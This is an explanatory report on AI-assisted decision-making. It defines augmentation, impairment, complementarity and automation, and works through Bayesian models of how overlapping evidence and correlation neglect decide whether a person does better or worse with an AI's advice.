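# Augmentation, impairment, complementarity and automation: what happens when a person decides with an AI's help, and which conditions decide it

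## The three performances compared and the names of the outcomes

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system offers advice and a person makes the final decision. Doctors work this way when software estimates which patients are likely to return to hospital, and judges do when a program estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Some people decide better with the advice than without it, some decide worse, and on some tasks the AI would have done better alone. Researchers call the possible outcomes augmentation, impairment, complementarity and automation. Two of these outcomes can hold at once, and one of the names has two meanings within a single paper.

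For example, a dermatologist and an AI program might each sort the same 200 photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant, working separately. A second dermatologist, as skilled as the first, then sorts them with the program's answers in view and makes the final decision on each. A laboratory has already established the true diagnoses, and checking the answers against them gives three scores: the human alone, the AI alone and the team. "Team" is the usual term for a person who sees the AI's output and then decides.

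### Loss, updating and precision

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Theorists more often work with loss, the average penalty per decision, so lower is better. For yes-or-no answers, the simplest penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. For numerical estimates, the penalty is usually the squared error.

Whether the person or the AI does better can depend on the choice of loss, so "the AI alone did best" means only that it did best on the measure used. Suppose the dermatologist misses 2 cancers and raises 22 false alarms on the 200 photographs, while the program misses 8 cancers and raises 12 false alarms. The program is more accurate, at 90 per cent to the dermatologist's 88. But if a false alarm counts as 1 and a missed cancer as 10, the dermatologist's total penalty is 42 and the program's is 92.

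Bayesian updating is the standard account of how an ideal reasoner changes a belief when evidence comes in. The reasoner starts from a prior, the belief held before seeing the evidence, and multiplies its odds by how many times more common the evidence is when the belief is true than when it is false. If one lesion in ten at the clinic is malignant, the prior odds of malignancy are 1 to 9. If an irregular border is eight times as common in malignant lesions as in benign ones, seeing one raises the odds to 8 to 9, or about 47 per cent. A second clue of the same strength raises them to 64 to 9, or about 88 per cent, but only if the two clues are separate. If the second clue is the program's warning, and the program is reacting to the same border, the reasoner has counted one clue twice.

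The same idea applies to quantities such as prices, where each estimate is weighted by its precision, which is one divided by the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of its errors. Suppose houses on a street sell for 300,000 dollars on average, with a standard deviation of 60,000, and an appraiser's estimates typically miss by 30,000. The appraiser's estimate has half the spread and therefore four times the precision, so it gets four times the weight of the street average. If the appraiser says 360,000, the updated estimate is (300,000 + 4 × 360,000) / 5, or 348,000. The precisions of independent sources add up, and the expected squared error of the updated estimate is one divided by their sum.

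In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) build their model of AI-assisted decisions from these parts. The precision of the prior is τ₀, that of the human's evidence is τ_H and that of the AI's is τ_A. The human alone has loss L_H = 1/(τ₀ + τ_H), and the AI alone has loss L_AI = 1/(τ₀ + τ_A). If the street average has one unit of precision, the appraiser's loss is 1/5. An AI that typically misses by 20,000 has precision 9 in the same units and a loss of 1/10. The team's loss, L_team, is harder to write down because it depends on what information the two sources share and on how a real person combines them.

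### Four names for two comparisons

The four names that Amin and colleagues use come down to four inequalities:

- Augmentation: L_team < L_H. The person does better with the AI than without it.
- Impairment: L_team > L_H. The person does worse with the AI than without it.
- Complementarity: L_team < min(L_H, L_AI). The team does better than either of its members alone.
- Automation: L_AI < min(L_H, L_team). The AI alone does better than the person, with or without its help.

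Augmentation means that the team scores higher than the human alone, and impairment means that it scores lower, regardless of how the AI scores alone. Complementarity means that the team has the highest of the three scores, and automation means that the AI alone does. Complementarity therefore always implies augmentation, while automation can occur with either augmentation or impairment. Without ties, the three scores can be ordered in six ways. The accuracies in this table are invented.

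| Order, best to worst | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team, AI, human | 70% | 75% | 82% | Augmentation, complementarity |
| Team, human, AI | 78% | 71% | 84% | Augmentation, complementarity |
| AI, team, human | 62% | 88% | 80% | Augmentation, automation regime |
| AI, human, team | 74% | 86% | 70% | Impairment, automation regime |
| Human, team, AI | 87% | 68% | 81% | Impairment, human-best region |
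| Human, AI, team | 85% | 79% | 76% | Impairment, human-best region |

Outcomes can differ between tasks even when the AI is equally accurate on each. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy of 73 per cent the same across several tasks. On identifying birds, people alone scored 81 per cent and the team scored 90, which is complementarity. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent and the team scored 69. The AI raised those people's score by 14 percentage points, but they would have scored 73 per cent by accepting its answer every time.

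The result is easiest to misreport when the AI alone performs best, the team second and the human alone worst, because "AI assistance improved performance" is still true. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed eight studies that had credited AI explanations with improving people's decisions, and found that the AI alone had beaten the team in every one. In one of them, people estimating house prices were off by an average of $331,000 when working alone and $232,000 with the AI, while the AI alone was off by $200,000.

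A study that never scores the AI alone cannot tell this order apart from complementarity, and most studies never do. For Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents collected 1,955 comparisons of teams with unaided people, and only 171 comparisons came with a score for the AI alone. (On average the teams beat the unaided people and fell short of the better member.)

The order AI, human, team can lead to a different mistake, which is to remove the AI because its assistance has made the person worse. In the table's example, removing the AI raises the score from 70 to 74 per cent, but removing the person raises it to 86. The model of Amin and colleagues can produce this order. It does so, for example, when the prior and the human's evidence each have a precision of 1, the AI's evidence has a precision of 1.1, and the human already has 85 per cent of the AI's evidence but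 treats all of it as new. Their formulas then give losses of 0.476 for the AI, 0.500 for the human and 0.517 for the team.

This case also shows that "impairment" has two meanings. In their introduction, Amin and colleagues use the word for AI assistance that makes a person's decisions worse. In their phase diagram, a map of which party does best under which conditions, they use it to label the region where the human alone does best. In that region the team does worse than the human, so every case there is also impairment in the introduction's sense. But some cases of impairment in the introduction's sense fall outside that region, such as the one with losses of 0.476, 0.500 and 0.517, which lies in the region marked "automation".

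*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), by the same six researchers, keeps the diagram's labels in a later version of the model that scores yes-or-no decisions by accuracy. In that model, the two senses of "impairment" coincide for a person who ignores shared evidence altogether, because the AI has to be weaker than the human to make the team do worse than the human. This report keeps the terms separate because that overlap is a feature of the newer model. "Impairment" always means that the team does worse than the human alone, and the "human-best region" is the part of the map where the human alone does best.

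### Synergy and complementary team performance

Other researchers use different terms for the same comparisons. In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues call it "human augmentation" when the team beats the human alone, "AI augmentation" when it beats the AI alone, "human-AI synergy" when it beats both, and "negative synergy" when it does worse than both. Their synergy is therefore the same as complementarity. They took the idea from research on human groups, where "strong synergy" means that a group does better than its best member. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) treats synergy as human augmentation and AI augmentation together, which is equivalent to beating both.

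The older phrase is "complementary team performance", from Bansal and colleagues, who argued that a rational developer would deploy a team only if it added something to the decision. In *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024) defined it as a binary measure that equals 1 if the team's loss is strictly below the smaller of the two solo losses, and 0 otherwise. They recognized that a binary measure discards a lot of information, so they also proposed graded measures to go with it.

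In Hemmer and colleagues' example of 25 cases, the human gets 15 wrong and the AI gets 13 wrong, including 5 that both get wrong. The AI makes fewer errors, so a team could improve on its better member by at most 13 errors, which they call the complementarity potential. The human got 8 of those 13 cases right, so the team only needs to choose the human's answer. The other 5 need an answer that neither member gave. If the team makes 9 errors, the binary measure is 1, as it would be with 12 errors or none. The graded measure, the complementarity effect, is 13 − 9 = 4, or 31 per cent of the potential.

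The four names are based on the usual comparison, which sets the team against the better member's average. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) uses a harsher standard, an imaginary selector that picks the better answer in each case. In the 25-case example, the selector makes 5 errors and the team makes 9, so the team passes the usual test but fails this one. Ferrario proves that a team which only chooses between the human's answer and the AI's can never beat the selector. The selector is therefore a useful upper limit for such teams, but beating it is a strange requirement for a dermatologist who can only answer "benign" or "malignant".

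### Automation as a result and as a decision

In everyday speech, "automation" means that an employer has a machine take over work that a person used to do. In the inequalities, it means that the AI alone had the lowest loss. Amin and colleagues mix these two meanings when they describe automation as the regime "when AI should replace human decision-making outright". Campagner and colleagues use "Full Automation" in a third sense, for a rule for combining two judgments under which the final answer is always the AI's. A hospital could follow that rule even if the AI performed worse than the doctor and the doctor was still present.

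The result alone does not settle what the hospital should do, because the measure may leave out things the hospital cares about, and the people and cases in the study may differ from those in the clinic. Accuracy, for example, does not distinguish a missed cancer from a false alarm. Kong and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 88.4 per cent alone on multiple-choice questions, while paid online workers who saw its answers scored 85.1 per cent. They place that pairing in the automation regime, but warn that carrying "automation" recommendations over to medicine or hiring could do harm.

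Where legal or accountability rules require a person to make the final decision, letting the AI decide alone is not an option, so the practical question is whether the human-AI team does better than the human alone. Vaccaro and colleagues defend human augmentation as a measure for this reason.

### Complementarity as evidence of a reliable process

Complementarity is the outcome most researchers hope for, but the philosophers Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that it is a poor thing to aim at directly. They give four reasons. First, the concept has no settled theory behind it. Second, it is a yes-or-no verdict that can be reached only after the fact, because computing it requires the right answers, and anyone who had those when deciding would not need the AI. Third, it is purely relative. If a person gets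 40 per cent on a four-option test, an AI gets 45 and the team gets 50, the team has achieved complementarity but is still too inaccurate to rely on. Fourth, it leaves out the size of the gain and the time, training and attention needed to achieve it.

Their remedy comes from reliabilism, which Beddor calls one of the leading theories of justification in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (2026). Its central claim is that a belief is justified if a reliable process formed it. Durán had already extended the theory to algorithms as "computational reliabilism" in *Beyond transparency* (2025). On this view, someone may justifiably believe an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, and any method, metric or practice that bears on its reliability can be a sign of it.

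Ferrario and colleagues argue that a patient has good reason to accept an AI-assisted diagnosis if the whole procedure, including how the doctor consults the program, usually gets such cases right. They sort the signs of this reliability into three groups: how well the procedure performs, whether it meets the scientific standards of the field, and whether an institution trains, monitors and corrects the people and software involved. A record of complementarity belongs in the first group. It is evidence of reliability that later findings can overturn, not part of what makes the procedure reliable; in their words, it is "evidential rather than constitutive".

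The case of a perfect AI shows why complementarity cannot be a requirement. If an AI never errs, no team can beat it, so complementarity is impossible, yet a person who simply accepts its answers is following an excellent procedure. Ferrario and colleagues set this aside as a degenerate case, but a similar problem arises when an AI is nearly perfect. If it errs once in 200 photographs, the team has only one mistake to fix, and failing to fix it would be weak evidence of anything.

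The proposal deals well with the complaint about relative scores, because a person, an AI and a team that all perform poorly fail on the other signs even when the team does best. It also accounts for the resources that collaboration uses, which Ferrario and colleagues subtract from the gain at a rate each institution sets. If a team avoids 4 errors but takes 10 extra staff hours, and the hospital wants at least one error avoided for every two hours, the complementarity is real but too small to justify the extra time. The complaint about yes-or-no measurement was never very serious, since Hemmer and colleagues already had graded measures, and Ferrario and colleagues concede that using one would not change their core argument.

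The objection that complementarity can be measured only after the fact can be partly answered. A surgeon's track record is also measured after the fact, and patients sensibly rely on it, so a clinic's record of complementarity can give a patient a reason to accept today's diagnosis. It does not help the dermatologist who disagrees with the program about photograph 201 and has to pick one answer. The record may also become outdated when the software or the doctor's habits change, which Ferrario and colleagues treat as a matter for monitoring.

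The disputes over the theory behind the proposal also apply to the proposal itself. In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) asks how justification passes from a process to a belief, whether anyone can judge an artefact reliable without looking at its internal features, and what to do about errors whose source is hidden. Ferrario and colleagues reply with reporting checklists and continued monitoring, which should catch more failures but won't necessarily explain them.

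A good record is also not enough to predict where the next case of synergy will occur. Campagner and colleagues cite the proposal with approval, but argue that understanding synergy also requires explaining how people and AIs interact and how their errors differ.

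## Theory: what an AI adds to what a person already knows

How much an AI can improve a person's decisions depends on what its answers contain that the person does not already know. Amin and colleagues quantify this possible improvement in the first half of their model and separate it from the loss when people use the answers badly.

### The value of a signal

A signal is any observation that bears on the right decision, such as a blood test, an appraiser's estimate or a program's warning. Amin and colleagues define its value, v(S), as the most it could reduce a decision-maker's expected loss. This is the expected loss of the best decision possible without the signal, minus the expected loss of someone who uses the signal perfectly. The value is never negative, because a perfect user can ignore a worthless signal.

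For squared error, v(S) is the amount by which the signal reduces the variance of the unknown quantity. In the house-price example, guessing the street average gives a loss of 1, the appraiser's estimate 1/5 and the AI's 1/10, so the appraiser's evidence has a value of 0.8 and the AI's 0.9. Log loss penalizes forecasters more heavily the less probability they gave to what happened. Under that loss, v(S) equals the mutual information between the signal and the truth, a standard measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

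An appraiser who consults the AI already has some evidence, so the relevant quantity is the marginal value:

v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H)

H is the human's evidence, A is the AI's output, and v(A,H) is the value of having both. If the appraiser and the AI make independent errors, the precisions of the street average, the appraiser and the AI add up to 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, and the loss with both is 1/14, or 0.071. The AI reduces the appraiser's loss from 0.200 to 0.071, so its marginal value is 0.129. The same AI is worth 0.9 to a buyer who knows only the street average, because the buyer starts with much more error.

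An AI's marginal value is even lower when it uses the same evidence as the person. Amin and colleagues give the example of an AI that reads the same X-ray as an expert. It might help a non-expert a great deal but the expert hardly at all. If its developer makes it better at spotting features that experts never miss, its benchmark score will rise, but it will be no more useful to experts.

Two signals can also be far more useful together than apart. Suppose 0.1 per cent of patients have a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70 per cent of the patients who have it and 1 per cent of those who do not. A flag is 70 times as common among patients with the disease as among those without it, so one flag raises the odds of disease from 1 to 999 to 70 to 999, a probability of 6.5 per cent. If the doctor and the AI both flag a patient, and each relies on separate evidence, the second flag multiplies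 the odds by 70 again, to 4,900 to 999, a probability of 83.1 per cent.

If treatment makes sense only when the chance of disease is above 50 per cent, a flag from the doctor or the AI alone is not enough to justify it. Among a million patients, 1,000 have the disease, and a doctor with only one set of flags should treat nobody and so miss all 1,000. Treating only the patients flagged by both means treating 490 of the sick and about 100 healthy people. If a missed case and a needless treatment each count as one error, the total falls from 1,000 to about 610. By this measure, the AI has no value alone but prevents about 390 errors when added to the doctor's evidence. The gain disappears if the doctor and the AI always flag the same patients, because the second flag then adds no information.

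Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of an AI's marginal value to its standalone value can be any number from zero upwards. Their construction for large ratios resembles a set of chest scans in which a technician has mirrored a random half. The AI reports which lung contains a shadow, and only the doctor knows which scans the technician mirrored. Alone, the AI's report is no better than a coin toss and the doctor's knowledge is useless, but together they identify the lung. For ratios below one, they suppose that the human already has the same signal as the AI in some cases and no information in the others.

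Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, estimate the marginal value of an AI's output from records of past decisions, without knowing what evidence anyone had. They train one statistical model to predict the truth from people's decisions, and another to predict it from those decisions plus the AI's output. They then work out the best action under each set of predictions and compare the payoffs. In their experiment with people recruited online, an AI with a higher estimated marginal value improved people's decisions more.

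Their measure treats evidence that people had but didn't use as evidence they lacked, because neither kind affects people's decisions. It can also understate what people know, because an answer such as a doctor's "yes" or "no" leaves out most of what the doctor noticed. A doctor who uses the AI well could therefore do better than an estimate based only on those answers would predict.

### Marginal value and the behavioural penalty

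The marginal value is what a perfect user would gain. For everyone else, Amin and colleagues prove that

L_H − L_team = v(A|H) − behavioural penalty

The left side is the improvement over the human alone. The behavioural penalty is the average gap, measured by the loss function, between the decision an ideal user would make with both sets of evidence and the decision the person makes. If the penalty is larger than the marginal value, the result is impairment.

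For squared error the proof is short. The ideal estimate, m, is the expected true value given all the evidence. Any other estimate, d, has an expected loss equal to the variance around m plus (d − m)². If the ideal estimate for a house is 350,000 dollars and the appraiser settles on 362,000, the difference adds 12,000² to the expected squared error, however uncertain the price is. The average of these additions over all cases is the behavioural penalty. The ideal user's expected loss is lower than that of the human alone by v(A|H), so the person's actual gain is v(A|H) minus the penalty.

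The theorem holds for Bregman losses, for which the mean of the possible outcomes is always the best forecast. These include squared error and cross-entropy (the average log loss), but not the error rate on yes-or-no decisions. Researchers can still subtract the ideal user's error rate from the person's, but the difference depends on the odds as well as on how far apart the two decisions are. Answering "benign" when the ideal answer is "malignant" adds almost nothing to the expected error rate if the odds are nearly even, and a great deal if they are 20 to 1 in favor of "malignant".

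The earlier case, with losses of 0.476 for the AI, 0.500 for the human and 0.517 for the team, shows both terms. An ideal user would have had a loss of 0.4716, narrowly beating both the AI and the human alone. This is 0.0284 below the human's loss, and that difference is the marginal value. But the person treated familiar evidence as new, a mistake called correlation neglect, which added 0.0456 to the loss. The team therefore did worse than the human alone by 0.0172.

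An AI with a higher marginal value will not necessarily produce a larger gain, because people may misuse it more. The theorem also assumes that the human alone makes the best possible use of the evidence, which real people often fail to do. If a tired dermatologist overlooks an irregular border and the AI's warning prompts a second look, the measured gain can exceed the marginal value, because the AI has helped the dermatologist make better use of evidence that was already available.

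### Evidence as a pool of cues

Amin and colleagues work out how much of an AI's answer is new to a person by treating the evidence about a question as a pool of small cues, equally strong and with independent errors. If the question is what a house is worth, the cues might include its floor area, the state of its roof and the sale prices of neighbouring houses. The person averages one set of cues and the AI averages another, and some cues may be in both sets. The person's capability, τ_H, and the AI's, τ_A, are each proportional to the number of cues in their set. The overlap, λ, is the fraction of the AI's cues that the person already has. If cues differ in strength, stronger ones count for more.

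Suppose the appraiser has 4 cues and the AI has 9, each as precise as the street average, and 3 of them are the same. The overlap is then 3/9, or one third. The AI's estimate is a weighted average of the human's estimate, H, and a new part, Ã:

A = λH + (1 − λ)Ã

Ã is an estimate of the price in its own right, and its errors are independent of the human's. An ideal user can recover it by subtracting λH from the AI's estimate and dividing by 1 − λ. Its precision is

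τ̃ = (1 − λ)² / (1/τ_A − λ²/τ_H)

In the example, this is (4/9) / (1/9 − 1/36), or 5.33. The AI has six cues that the appraiser lacks, but the appraiser sees only the AI's estimate, so they cannot fully separate the new cues from the familiar ones. An appraiser who could inspect all nine cues would gain the full six units of precision. This is one argument for AI systems that show their evidence as well as their answer.

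An ideal user's loss is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H + τ̃). The table pairs the same appraiser, whose loss alone is 0.200, with five AIs.

| AI's cues | Cues the appraiser also has | Overlap | Loss of AI alone | Loss of ideal user with AI | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.100 | 0.097 | 0.103 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.143 | 0.091 | 0.109 |
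| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.200 | 0.179 | 0.021 |

The AI with six unfamiliar cues is much less accurate alone than the AI whose nine cues include all four of the appraiser's, but it adds more to the appraiser's judgment. So a better AI can be a worse assistant, even for an ideal user, but only if it overlaps more with what the user already knows. Amin and colleagues prove that, at a fixed overlap, an AI's marginal value always rises with its capability. The marginal value falls as the overlap grows or as the human becomes more expert.

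Kong and colleagues use the same pool for yes-or-no questions. Each cue shifts the odds towards one answer, and each party adds up the shifts from its own cues. Overlap means the same as before, and a party's capability determines its accuracy. A party with a capability of 1 answers 76 per cent of questions correctly, and one with a capability of 4 answers 92 per cent.

### How many experts a correlated group is worth

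Statisticians had worked out what shared evidence costs long before this. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of experts with correlated errors gives only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. If J experts are equally accurate and every pair has an error correlation of ρ, the equivalent number is

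n = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of the error in the group's average. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (Fernandes, 2024) gives this variance as σ²[1 + (J − 1)ρ]/J, where σ² is the error variance of one expert. For n independent experts the variance would be σ²/n, and setting the two equal gives Clemen and Winkler's result. The variance never falls below ρσ², however many experts join, so the group is never worth more than 1/ρ independent experts. For example, at a correlation of 0.5, a thousand experts are worth slightly less than two independent ones.

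The same limit applies to people who consult several AIs. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with equally correlated errors could not raise that number above 2.6.

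When the human and the AI are equally capable, the formula of Amin and colleagues reduces to Clemen and Winkler's. The correlation between their errors is then λ, and the human's precision plus the precision the AI adds is 2τ/(1 + λ), the same as that of 2/(1 + λ) independent experts. If the person already knows half of the AI's cues, the two together are as precise as 1.33 independent experts. Clemen also studied experts whose opinions depend on shared information in *Combining Overlapping Information* (1987). The newer model, from Amin and colleagues, adds a user who may combine the evidence badly, and compares that user with the human alone and the AI alone.

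*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) attributes an equivalent formula to Hogarth (1978). The formula led Hogarth to advise adding experts who lower the group's average correlation, not just those with the best individual records. That advice would favour the AI with six unfamiliar cues over the one with nine.

The cue pool leaves out correlation between different cues. Broomell and Budescu's own model included it, and they found that it was central to how closely experts agreed. A blurred photograph, for example, could mislead both a dermatologist who looks at a lesion's border and a program that measures its colour. Their errors would be correlated, but because they use different cues, counting shared cues would put their overlap at zero. The formulas can handle this if λ stands for the statistical dependence between the two signals and the signals follow a joint normal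 distribution. A developer can then no longer use λ to work out which evidence to look for.

### Whether overlap stays the same as AI improves

Amin and colleagues argue that overlap is mainly a property of the domain. Suppose an AI could obtain 1,000 cues about a medical question, and a doctor has 300 of them. An AI that picks up 100 of the 1,000 at random will share about 30 with the doctor. A better AI that picks up 800 will share about 240. The overlap is about 30 per cent of the AI's cues in both cases, because as the AI improves it picks up cues the doctor has and cues the doctor lacks in the same proportions. The researchers expect this to hold from one generation of AI to the next, as with GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5, as long as the source of the information stays much the same.

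If they are right, a hospital could measure the overlap once and predict how its doctors would fare with better AIs by changing only τ_A. But the overlap can change when the AI gains access to new kinds of evidence. A program that starts to receive sound from the examination room might pick up a cough that only the doctor used to hear. The overlap can also change when people work differently. If doctors stop checking what the program already measures and spend the time talking to patients, the overlap will fall.

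In their later paper, Kong and colleagues make the more cautious claim that random sampling keeps the overlap constant only on average, and that two AIs with different training data, objectives or architectures can overlap differently with the same person. They estimated different overlaps for the two language models in their data.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption of random sampling, because developers do not train AIs on random samples of the evidence. Early models may learn mostly what textbooks and websites repeat most often, which professionals are also most likely to know. The overlap between what the AI and the professional know would then start high and fall as later models learned rarer material. A hospital that relied on an old measurement of the overlap would underestimate what a new AI could add.

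Some indirect evidence supports the claim that domains differ. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of questions that are easy for people, compares human accuracy with that of 18 AI models. Across 19 question types, the models tended to be more accurate on the types where people were less accurate (rank correlation −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models had trouble counting objects and reading text in images. People and models have different strengths, but average scores don't show whether a person and a model rely on the same cues when they answer a particular question.

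### The ideal user

An ideal user knows how reliable both parties are and how their evidence overlaps, and combines everything correctly. The AI cannot impair this person's decisions, because the person can always ignore it. The person also cannot do worse than the AI alone, because they can copy its answer. The value v(A,H) is therefore at least as large as both v(H) and v(A). In the cue model, the ideal user does better than either party alone whenever each has evidence that the other lacks.

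The most important exception is an AI whose evidence includes all of the human's. In the table's third row, the AI's nine cues include the appraiser's four. The AI's other five cues add a precision of 5, which raises the appraiser's precision from 4 to 9, the same as the AI's. In Kong and colleagues' version, the ideal user gives their own evidence a weight of zero and copies the AI, so the team and the AI tie. If the person already has all of the AI's evidence, the team ties with the human alone. A doctor who has felt a patient's abdomen has at least one cue that a program reading the patient's records does not, so even a very capable program may lack some of the doctor's evidence.

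If a team does worse than the human alone or the AI alone, and not by chance, the cause according to the model must be how the person used the AI. The person may still have reasoned carefully, because how much weight to give each party depends on when each tends to be correct and how often they make the same mistakes. A radiologist who knows only a program's average accuracy cannot work this out. Amin and colleagues cite a more general theorem by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), which shows that without data on how two parties' predictions vary together, no method can guarantee a combined prediction better than both, except under restrictive conditions.

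The model also assumes that the person is trying to minimize the same loss that the researchers measure. A doctor who orders an extra scan for fear of a lawsuit may have weighed the evidence perfectly, but a study that scores only diagnostic accuracy would count the decision as part of the behavioural penalty.

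## Theory: how double counting shared evidence produces impairment and automation

An ideal user allows for the evidence they share with the AI. In the second half of their model, Amin and colleagues replace this user with one who wrongly believes that their own judgment and the AI's rest on separate evidence. This is the user's only mistake, since they know how accurate both judgments are and weigh both correctly against the prior.

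This belief is correlation neglect, and everything that goes wrong in the model follows from it. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) reports experimental evidence that many people are prone to this error.

### The team's loss

The person's estimate, d, is an average of the prior mean μ₀, their own estimate H and the AI's estimate A, with each weighted by its precision:

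d = (τ₀μ₀ + τ_H H + τ_A A) / T, where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

This would be the best possible estimate if the sources were independent, but it double counts any evidence they share. In the cue model, H is the average of the person's cues and A is the average of the AI's. If each cue has one unit of precision, τ_H H is the sum of the person's cues and τ_A A is the sum of the AI's, so every shared cue enters the total twice.

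If the appraiser has 4 cues and the AI has 9, with 3 shared between them, and the street average counts as one more cue, the appraiser's estimate combines 11 pieces of evidence. The 3 shared cues each have a weight of 2 and the other 8 each have a weight of 1, for a total weight of 14. The expected squared error of this weighted average is the sum of the squared weights divided by the square of the total weight, which is (3 × 4 + 8 × 1) / 14², or 0.102.

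In general, a shared cue adds 4 to the sum of squares, where two separate cues would add 1 each. The excess is 2 for every shared cue. The shared cues have a combined precision of λτ_A, so

L_team = (T + 2λτ_A) / T² = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The term 1/T is the loss the person expects, and it would be the actual loss if the evidence were separate. The appraiser expects a loss of 1/14, or 0.071, but has a loss of 0.102. The other term, 2λτ_A/T², is the difference of 0.031. An ideal user facing the same overlap has a loss of 0.097, so about 0.025 of the difference arises because the AI has less to add, and only about 0.005 comes from double counting.

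Even so, that 0.005 changes the outcome. The AI alone has a loss of 0.100. With the AI's help, an ideal appraiser has a lower loss, which is complementarity. If the appraiser neglects the correlation, the loss is slightly higher than the AI's, which is automation.

### Why one half is the critical overlap

The team does better than the human alone if its loss is below 1/(τ₀ + τ_H). Writing P for τ₀ + τ_H, the condition is

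P(P + τ_A + 2λτ_A) < (P + τ_A)²

Subtracting P² from both sides and dividing by τ_A leaves P(1 + 2λ) < 2P + τ_A, or

τ_A > (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

The right-hand side is the augmentation threshold. If the overlap is below one half, the threshold is negative, so even the weakest AI helps. If the overlap is above one half, an AI helps only if its capability exceeds the threshold, and a weaker one makes the person's decisions worse.

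The critical value is one half because double counting an old cue does almost exactly as much harm as a new cue does good. Suppose a person has 100 equally strong cues and no prior, which gives a loss of 0.01000. Adding one new cue lowers the loss to 1/101, or 0.00990. Counting an old cue twice instead raises the loss to 103/101², or 0.01010. A weak AI brings only a few cues, so it helps if most of them are new to the person and hurts if most are old.

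A stronger AI can help even when the person already has most of its cues. Its new cues keep adding information, while the harm from double counting eventually shrinks, because that harm comes from giving some cues more weight than others that are just as good. If an AI repeats 33 of the person's 100 cues and adds nothing new, the loss rises from 0.01000 to 0.01125. If it repeats all 100, every cue has a weight of 2, so the average is the same as before and the loss is again 0.01000.

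An AI harms this person most when it repeats about a third of the cues they already have. Differentiating the team's loss shows that, at a given overlap λ above one half, the most harmful AI has a capability of (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1)/(2λ + 1). It multiplies the human's loss by (2λ + 1)²/(8λ), which is 1.02 at an overlap of 0.67, 1.07 at 0.85 and 1.125 at full overlap. Consulting an AI can therefore raise the loss of someone whose only mistake is correlation neglect by at most 12.5 per cent. If an experiment finds a much larger increase, double counting cannot be the whole explanation, and the participants may also have overestimated the AI's capability.

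Kong and colleagues find the same thresholds for yes-or-no questions when the two answers are equally likely beforehand and the person gives the AI's evidence full weight. The thresholds match exactly if the squared-error model has a flat prior (τ₀ = 0), meaning that the person starts with no idea of the answer. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions then depends only on the corresponding squared-error loss. Since that loss can rise by at most 12.5 per cent, accuracy can fall by at most about 1.4 percentage points.

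### When the AI alone overtakes the team

The team's loss depends on the total precision and on the amount of shared evidence, regardless of which party is the human. The comparison with the AI alone is therefore a mirror image of the comparison with the human alone. What matters for it is the share of the person's cues that the AI also has, which is c = λτ_A/τ_H. The two conditions are:

- The team beats the human alone if λ < 1/2 + τ_A / (2(τ₀ + τ_H)).
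- The team beats the AI alone if c < 1/2 + τ_H / (2(τ₀ + τ_A)).

The appraiser's AI has 3 of the appraiser's 4 cues, so c is 0.75. This is above the limit of 1/2 + 4/20, or 0.70, so the AI does better without the appraiser. The appraiser is now the weak assistant, who mostly repeats evidence the AI already has.

Amin and colleagues express the same condition as a threshold for AI capability at a fixed overlap. Replacing c with λτ_A/τ_H and multiplying out gives a quadratic equation for the point where the AI and the team tie:

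2λτ_A² + (2λτ₀ − τ_H)τ_A − τ_H(τ₀ + τ_H) = 0

Its positive root is the automation threshold:

τ_auto = [τ_H − 2λτ₀ + √((τ_H − 2λτ₀)² + 8λτ_H(τ₀ + τ_H))] / (4λ)

At the appraiser's overlap of one third, the threshold is 8.52 cues, and the AI with 9 cues is just past it. The threshold falls as the overlap rises.

### The overlap limit and the prior

The augmentation and automation thresholds meet where the person and the AI are equally capable. At that point λ and c are the same number, and both conditions become

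λ < 1/2 + τ_H / (2(τ₀ + τ_H))

Below this limit, a person and an equally capable AI do better together than either does alone, and above it they do worse. Above the limit, changing the AI's capability cannot produce complementarity. If the AI is weaker than the person, the person would do better to ignore it. If it is stronger, the team may do better than the person alone, but the AI alone does better than the team.

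The limit depends on the prior because people who double count also give their evidence too much weight relative to what they knew beforehand. In the earlier example, the appraiser weighted an estimate of 360,000 dollars four times as heavily as the street average of 300,000 and arrived at 348,000. Suppose an AI now reports 360,000 based on the same four cues. An appraiser who takes this as independent confirmation moves to (300,000 + 8 × 360,000) / 9, or about 353,000, although the AI has added no new evidence. Without the street average, the estimate would be 360,000 both before and after the AI's report.

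With a flat prior, the overlap limit is therefore 1, so complementarity is possible at any overlap below 1. If the prior is much more precise than the person's own evidence, the limit falls towards one half.

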